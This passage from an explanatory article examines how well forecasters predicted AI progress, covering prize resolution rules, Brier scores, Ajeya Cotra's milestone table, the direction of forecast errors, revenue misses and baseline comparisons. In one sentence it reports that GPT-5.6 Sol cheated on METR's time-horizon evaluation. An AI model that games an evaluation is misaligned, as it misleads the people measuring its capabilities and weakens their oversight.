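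Mathematics also shows how much a resolution rule can affect a score. The panel gave probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027. The rule required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution is published. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for this reason, and 40% for 2030. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Because the institute can't recognize the solution before September 2028, Mayland's 2% should earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off", but it would score 0.005 under the panel's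 rule. If the solution holds up, both forecasts will have scored well because of the delay in awarding the prize, regardless of how well the forecasters understood AI's progress in mathematics.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark and far too little revenue. For 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance of more than 15 hours. In early March, she wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that her median already seemed much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in April. Whether any model has passed 24 hours depends on how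 the scorer treats GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

Cotra also named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, she reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not yet |
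| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding | Not yet |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding text game or visual novel | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

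Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The table is weaker evidence of this than her estimate suggests. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they were spread evenly. By then, AI had definitely achieved two, or four if the probable and ambiguous cases count. Only a success can settle these questions before the deadline, so a mid-year review can show that a forecast was too slow long before it can show that one was too fast. The ambiguous case matters most for the eventual score. AI had found the mathematics, but critics doubted that it could write the paper. If this case counts as a success, the forecast's penalty is 0.64, and otherwise it is 0.04.

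### Do the errors point the same way?

Most of the recent benchmark forecasts that missed underestimated progress. Forecasters underestimated it in the 2022 tournament, in the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath, and on four of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, though two of those four forecasts were almost exact. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of five would be too low 19% of the time.

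However, the survey, Pimpale and colleagues and the *AI 2027* scenario all overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario had forecast 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%. It also found that, across all the scenario's measurable predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace when each category has equal weight. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the average to 75% and the median to 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

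The errors therefore depend on who made the forecasts and when. The arrival of reasoning models explains part of this. In the 2025 survey, people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median forecast for FrontierMath about 30 points below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards were about ten points too high. Todd attributes his early misses to not knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and to forecasting a rate halfway between the old and new trends. Many forecasters faced the same uncertainty at the same time, so their errors amount to far fewer independent mistakes than the number of benchmarks suggests.

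The choice of questions may explain the rest. Question writers favour tasks that are easy to specify and mark, and developers can train AI on such tasks. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which made them disproportionately easy for AI. New benchmarks also tend to start with low scores, which leaves more room for results to exceed a forecast than to fall short of it. On FrontierMath, where the starting score was 2%, a forecast of 40% could have been 60 points too low but only about 40 points too high.

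Revenue is evidence against this explanation, because developers can't train a model on it the way they can on a test. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organizers had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, and growth at the top of the range respondents mentioned, the forecast would have been only $19.2 billion. Respondents did overestimate the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

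Forecasters who choose their own questions are even harder to judge. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gave no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate could reflect well-calibrated forecasts of about 50% or overconfident forecasts of nearly 100%.

Comparing forecasters with a simple baseline partly avoids the selection problem because both face the same questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better over all 38 resolved questions than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the extended trend. Many of those questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, such as the cost of hydrogen, which suit simple rules. The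 no-change rule would have failed badly on AI benchmarks, so it is more useful to compare those forecasts with a trend estimated on the day of the forecast. None of these studies reports that comparison for the survey's five benchmarks.
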